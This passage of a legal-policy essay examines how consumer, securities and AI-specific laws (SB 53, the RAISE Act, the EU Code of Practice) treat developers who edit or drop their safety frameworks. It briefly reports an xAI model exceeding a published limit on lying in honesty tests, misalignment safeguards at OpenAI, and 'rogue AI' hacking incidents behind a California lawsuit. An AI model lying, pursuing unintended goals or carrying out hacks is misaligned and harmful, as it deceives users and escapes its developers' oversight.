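The Digital Services Act does not set a notice period. It defines terms and conditions as the clauses that govern the contract between the company and its users, whatever the company calls them. A usage policy that customers must accept would fit that definition, but a safety framework probably would not. How far the act covers chatbots is also disputed, since it was written for services that carry or store other people's content.

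The 2019 regulation is the strictest of the three. The platform has to send the notice in a form that the business can keep, and allow more than 15 days if the business needs longer to adapt. A change made without proper notice is void. With narrow exceptions, the platform may not make changes retroactive, which is close to the rule the FTC applied to Gateway. But the regulation usually doesn't protect a business that only buys access to a model from an AI developer, because that business is not selling through a platform. The European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in November 2025, so its status may have changed since.

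Under the 1993 directive, an unfair term does not bind the consumer. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes terms that let a business change the contract unilaterally without a valid reason given in the contract. For open-ended contracts, such as most subscriptions, a business may reserve the right to make changes if it must give reasonable notice and the consumer is free to end the contract. A clause saying "we may change these terms at any time without notice" is therefore weak protection for a developer with European customers.

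### When a safety pledge could support a legal claim

These rules protect people who have a contract with a company or have given it their data. Someone who reads a safety framework usually has no contract with the developer and has given it no data, or has a contract that does not mention the framework. If the developer deletes a pledge, this reader, unlike Douglas, has no earlier terms to rely on, and the developer has none of the reader's data to misuse.

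Deception law is more promising because it does not always require a contract. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court held that false advertising law could apply to Nike's public statements that its suppliers treated workers properly, even though Nike made them in press releases and letters rather than in shoe advertisements. The court reasoned that Nike was making factual claims about its own business to potential customers. Two years later, California's voters limited private lawsuits of this kind to people who have lost money or property.

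The 1Health.io case offers the closest parallel to a safety pledge. On a web page about its privacy practices, the company claimed to "exceed industry-standard security practices". The FTC called the claim deceptive because the company had left the health reports of at least 2,383 customers in publicly accessible storage, despite at least three warnings. An AI developer could face much the same charge if it claimed on its website to protect its model weights better than its rivals but left them similarly exposed.

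The possible claims differ in who can bring them and what they have to prove:

| Claim | Who can bring it | What they must prove | Main obstacle for a safety pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception under the FTC Act | the FTC | a statement likely to mislead reasonable customers on a material point | showing that customers care about the pledge |
| False advertising in California | public prosecutors, and customers who lost money | for customers, that they also relied on the statement | the product may have worked as expected |
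| Securities fraud | investors, and the securities regulator | a material false statement made knowingly or recklessly; investors must also show reliance and a loss | the pledge may be too vague |
| Breach of contract | the customer | that the pledge was part of the contract | most contracts exclude statements made elsewhere |

A claim therefore has to rest on a specific statement. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 over breaches of its ethics code, investors sued because the company had promoted the code. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in 2017, calling such codes "inherently aspirational". Investors in the mining company Massey Energy also sued, after an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010. Massey had publicised its accident rates as proof of its safety, and a judge let the case go ahead in 2012. Investors could check those figures. On that reasoning, "safety is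 at the heart of everything we do" would support no claim, but "an outside group tested this model before release" might.

The statement also has to matter to a purchase or an investment. Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in *Remarks for Venable Ad Law Symposium* (2026) that buyers need the information material to their decision, but that a car buyer does not need to know how the engine works. A developer could argue that its testing policy is like the engine. For a hospital or a bank choosing a model, though, outside testing is more like a crash test rating, and a developer whose sales team cites the policy to win the contract can hardly call it irrelevant.

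Timing decides many of these claims. Suppose that a developer's page contains the sentence "An outside group will test every model before we release it", and that three customers buy a subscription after reading the page. (The example is invented.)

| Date of purchase | The developer stops testing on 1 February and deletes the sentence on 1 May | The developer deletes the sentence on 1 February and stops testing on 1 May |
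|---|---|---|
| 10 January | the pledge was still true | the pledge was still true |
| 10 March | the pledge was on the page and false | there was no pledge on the page |
| 10 June | there was no pledge on the page | there was no pledge on the page |

Only the customer who bought in March, while the false pledge was posted, has a strong claim. A developer that deletes the pledge before changing its practice may never make a false statement, even if it doesn't announce the deletion. Deception law therefore gives companies a reason to remove pledges they expect to break, but does not by itself require them to announce the removal.

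The January customer has some argument. If the developer already planned to stop testing, the pledge was misleading when the customer read it. If the customer paid for a year in advance, the case begins to resemble Gateway's, because the developer took the money on one set of promises and then changed them. FTC staff made a similar point in 2024, writing that users may have no recourse once a company has attracted them with a promise and then backed out of it. But they were writing about data, which a customer cannot take back. A customer who has lost only a safety pledge can usually cancel, and the FTC would have to explain what injury remained after that.

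Anthropic's removal of its White House commitments in 2025 would have made a weak deception case. The company said it still followed them, and there was little sign that its practice had changed, so it is hard to identify a false statement. Google's old promise not to build weapons was specific, but few people choose a search engine or an email service because of it. Employees may have relied on it when they took their jobs. American courts sometimes enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on to their detriment, but such a claim is weak when the promise appears in a published policy that the company reserves the right to revise.

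xAI's framework of August 2025 comes closer, although xAI did not edit it. Its limit on how often a model may lie in an honesty test was exact, and it was still on the website when the company released a coding model that exceeded it. xAI could repeat its argument that the limit did not apply to such models, and a customer would still have to show that the limit had affected the decision to buy.

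Under Europe's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a company misleads consumers if it advertises that it is bound by a voluntary code of conduct and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it, and the breach is likely to affect what an average consumer buys. If the Seoul commitments count as such a code, the promise to publish a safety framework by a fixed date would probably be firm enough, while a promise to give priority to research would not. If a developer removes the commitments from its website and mentions them nowhere else in its marketing, it becomes harder to prove that the developer was presenting itself as bound when any later breach occurred.

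The Gateway charge that best fits silent edits is that the company promised to tell customers about material changes and did not. Some AI developers have made similar promises about their safety frameworks. Anthropic, for example, has undertaken to record the differences between versions in a changelog. If a developer makes that promise and then leaves a weakened obligation out of the changelog, the promise is false, whatever the merits of the new policy. The FTC would still have to show that the omission mattered to customers. People who have bought nothing have no claim under any of these consumer rules, which is why the newer AI statutes put duties directly on developers.

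## Laws that make developers publish changes to safety frameworks

Three sets of rules require AI developers to disclose changes to their safety frameworks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its first version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of California's wording. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the European rules, which companies can sign as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act.

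| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | the same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" |
| Document | "frontier AI framework" | the same | "Safety and Security Framework" |
| Changes | material modifications | the same | any update |
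| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | five business days after approval |
| Recipient | the public | the public | the EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public |
| Reasons | a "justification" | the same | a changelog saying how and why |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
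| Enforcer | state attorney general | state attorney general | European Commission |

Illinois has also passed a law on the most advanced models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American think tank AEI.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act, as Meta chose to do in 2025. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Code's chairs wrote in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they had drafted the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

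### What counts as a material change

Neither American statute defines "material modification", so each developer has to decide whether a change needs a justification, and the attorney general can disagree later. A sensible test is whether the edit changes the developer's obligations. Anthropic called its footnote on insider threats a minor edit, although it excluded the employees best placed to steal a model's weights. A developer that took the same view of such an edit today might publish no reasons for it. The EU Code avoids this problem because its rule covers every update.

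The statutes are also vague about the justification. A developer doesn't have to list its changes, mark them in the text or keep the old version online, so it could replace a PDF, add one paragraph of reasons and leave readers to find the differences. But the justification has to be for "that modification", so a developer that makes five material changes and explains only four has arguably broken the rule. OpenAI's April 2025 revision, which had an incomplete list of changes, would be a good test case if it happened now.

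Both states also prohibit a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. They prohibit large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. A changelog entry that presents a weakened testing promise as a clarification could therefore be illegal even if the framework's full text is online. The developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

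Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must then describe the redaction and the reason for it, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

### One weakened promise under three rules

Suppose that a large developer has signed the EU Code and offers its models in New York. It promises in its framework that an outside group will test every model before release. On Monday 1 February 2027, its board approves a version that requires outside testing only for models more capable than any it has released before. The new version takes effect at once. (The example is invented.)

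| Deadline | What the developer must do | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | give the AI Office the unredacted text, with a changelog, version number and date | EU Code |
| 3 March | post the new framework and a justification on its website | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
| none | publish a summary, but only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks | EU Code |

The European regulator therefore gets a more detailed record than the public does, and gets it sooner. The public may not get its record until 30 days after the change. A single web page can meet both states' requirements.

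Suppose the developer releases a smaller model on 10 February without outside testing. The new version allows this, but the public may still see the old promise on the website for up to three more weeks. The statutes don't make clear which version the developer has to follow in the meantime. The attorney general could argue that the published text binds the developer until it posts another, since the law requires it to comply with the framework it publishes. The developer could answer that the law gives it 30 days to publish a change it has already made. Even if the developer is right, leaving up a promise it no longer keeps could count as a misleading statement about how it manages risk. A developer can avoid the problem by publishing the new version on the day it takes effect.

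The developer might also restore the old promise on 20 February, after the release. Read literally, the statutes would still require it to publish and explain the February version, because it made a material modification. But if the weaker text never appeared online, outsiders would probably not know to ask for it.

### Enforcement so far

An early accusation under SB 53 was that OpenAI had failed to follow its safety framework, not that it had edited it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) for models with this rating, and that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without them. According to Gallagher, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the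 safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously for long periods. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure that ability and relies on substitute tests.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, found nothing ambiguous in the documents. He said that OpenAI would not "admit they didn't follow their plan or update it before the release". OpenAI could apparently have complied with SB 53 by deleting the requirement the day before the release and publishing its reasons within 30 days, without changing the model's safeguards.

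California has since sued OpenAI, following hacking incidents involving the company's models. On 16 November 2026 the California Attorney General's Office, in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The announcement is about cybersecurity incidents, not an edited framework. However, Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also alleges deceptive safety claims, which makes OpenAI's published statements relevant. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack, and that Scott Wiener, the law's author, called that a mistake.

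No one seems to have brought a public case over the 30-day rule itself yet. In Europe, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

Some federal politicians want to replace state AI laws with a single national policy. In November 2025 Congress considered overriding state laws on AI risks through a clause in its annual defence bill. The California Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) that a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general had written to oppose the clause. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome, according to the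 law firm Alston & Bird. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override such laws. Gallagher points out that its proposal contained no federal requirement to have a safety framework.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In March 2026, the law firm Cooley advised companies in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* that the New York and California laws would both stand until Congress or the courts acted. California was still putting SB 53 into practice in November 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026).

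If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, American developers could again revise their frameworks without publicly explaining why. Signatories of the EU Code would still have to send each revision to the AI Office, but the public might see only a summary or nothing at all.

### What the rules do not reach

Most of the best-known edits to safety pledges would fall outside the American publication rule even now:

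| Edit | Document | Would the 30-day rule apply today? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic removes its White House commitments | transparency page | no |
| OpenAI drops "safely" from its mission | tax return | no |
| Google drops its promise not to build weapons | AI principles | no |
| OpenAI drops its ban on military use | usage policy | no |
| OpenAI narrows its tests of fine-tuned models | safety framework | yes, if this is the framework it uses to comply |
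| Anthropic delays its deadline for defining ASL-4 | safety framework | yes, on the same condition |

The rule covers only some of the safety promises that a framework might contain. The statutes define the framework as procedures for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A developer can keep promises about bias, children or elections in other documents and change them without notice.

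Usage policies get some indirect coverage. A developer that releases a new model above the computing threshold must publish a report that includes any general restrictions on the model's use. These reports could give watchdogs a dated record of the restrictions at each release, but a developer that drops one between releases doesn't have to report the change until its next release.

The ban on misleading statements is broader than the publication rule because it covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk in any document. A company could face a penalty if it claimed on its transparency page to test every model for biological risks but didn't do so. But deleting the claim would not by itself be a false statement.

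Neither state prohibits a developer from weakening its framework. According to a California Legislature analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to say whether and how they manage the risks. The first version of New York's act would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley notes that the amended act dropped this ban, along with a yearly independent audit and maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million.

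The EU Code partly limits how far companies can weaken their frameworks, because signatories promise to keep them "at least state-of-the-art". A company that dropped a test all its competitors still used might break the Code even if it fully documented the change. The limit would be much weaker if the leading companies all dropped the same test. Signatories must also review their frameworks at least once a year after a model reaches the market, and record any failure to follow them, with the reasons. The Code's rule on publication does not mention these reviews.

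American penalties are small for the largest companies. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, at which rate it would earn California's maximum penalty in about 26 minutes. The European maximum for a company with that revenue would be about $600 million. A state lawsuit could still hurt a company's reputation, and several violations could bring several penalties, but a developer might accept the risk for the sake of a valuable release.

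### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

The Midas Project objects that this makes Anthropic's detailed promises legally unenforceable. Gallagher thinks the compliance framework requires so little that Anthropic can easily follow it. Anthropic had publicly supported SB 53 as a way to make every company explain how it manages risk. Gallagher argues that if even the company with the best reputation for safety uses the law to minimise its commitments, the others will do the same.

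Anthropic explains on its transparency page that its Responsible Scaling Policy reflects what the company thinks best practices should be, even where this "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" what regulations require. A company may reasonably want room to try out promises that no regulator has asked for. The compliance framework covers some subjects that the page does not list under the voluntary policy's thresholds, including hacking and harmful manipulation, so it isn't narrower in every respect.

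Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the SB 53 framework probably made little difference to what the public learned about version 3.0 of the policy, in which Anthropic gave up its general pledge to pause. If SB 53 had applied to that policy, Anthropic would have had until 26 March 2026 to publish the new text and a justification. It published both on 24 February, the first day of that period. The separation has a larger effect on enforcement, because if Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in the voluntary policy, the attorney general would have trouble seeking a penalty for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework".

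A court might not accept this division. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy fits that definition well. The attorney general could argue that a company has to comply with every such document it publishes, whatever it calls them. Anthropic could reply that the law requires one framework covering ten listed subjects, which it has supplied. This seems the more natural reading, but nobody appears to have tested it in court.

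New York may require more detailed safety frameworks than California. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A framework that is just specific enough for California could therefore fall short in New York from January 2027.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has two documents. It wrote a second framework in 2026 to explain how its practices fit new laws. A watchdog should find out which document each developer uses for compliance and monitor the others at least as closely, since no law requires the company to explain changes to them.

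### Whether the rules should be stronger

In Gallagher's view, the current laws set few minimum standards for frameworks, require no independent check on whether companies follow them, and don't stop companies from weakening them. She would model a remedy on financial accounting, where a nonprofit board of experts writes the standards under the supervision of a federal regulator. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system, in which the government would set goals and license competing private bodies to work out how to meet them. Gallagher argues that audits alone would achieve little, because an auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed an undemanding framework.

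Two narrower measures would address silent edits more directly. One is a public register, in which each developer would file its current safety commitments, including voluntary ones, with a government office that keeps every entry permanently. To withdraw a pledge, the developer would file the date and its reasons. Readers could then trace commitments as easily as they can trace the mission statement in OpenAI's tax returns. If a register had existed in March 2025, readers could have quickly checked whether Anthropic still stood by its White House commitments.

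The other measure is to require developers to give notice before a change instead of after it. If the developer in the example had to publish its weaker promise 30 days before relying on it, customers and outside testers could object before the untested model came out. Developers could still strengthen a promise immediately. European law already requires online platforms to give businesses 15 days' notice of new terms.

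The main argument against stricter standards is that nobody yet knows what they should be. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define good practice, and that SB 53 is arguably better for not trying. Ziosi et al., writing for Carnegie, also warn that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, though acting too late could leave people exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws. This is a good argument against writing a particular test into a statute now, but a poor one against a register or advance notice, because neither requires the government to know which tests work.

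Other objections do apply to those two measures:

- Companies may promise less if every promise goes on file. Anthropic's thin compliance framework is some evidence of this, since the company put its more detailed promises in the document that the law does not enforce. A register that only recorded withdrawals, without punishing them, would discourage promises less.
- Somebody has to decide what counts as a pledge. A signed commitment to a government is an easy case, but a remark in an interview is not.
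- A waiting period could trap a developer in a promise that it has just found it cannot keep, or that has become dangerous to keep. The law could allow urgent changes if the developer explained them the same day.
- American courts limit how far a state can force companies to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a Californian rule that made social networks report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A register limited to promises that companies had already published would be easier to defend, but companies might still challenge it.

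Advance notice of weakened obligations seems worth these drawbacks. Anthropic used to promise to publish changes to its framework before they took effect, and it gave customers 35 days' notice of its latest usage policy, so advance notice is workable. The case for a register is a little weaker because a register's value depends on including voluntary commitments, which are the hardest to define.

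New York could create part of a register without a new statute. The RAISE Act sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish a list of large developers that have registered with it. The act also lets the office consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. If the office required this and published dated copies, readers could compare versions without relying on the developer's archive. It is less certain that the office could also demand lists of voluntary commitments. The act allows "additional reporting or publication requirements" that promote safety and transparency, but a developer could object that a rule about voluntary pledges goes beyond a law about catastrophic risk.
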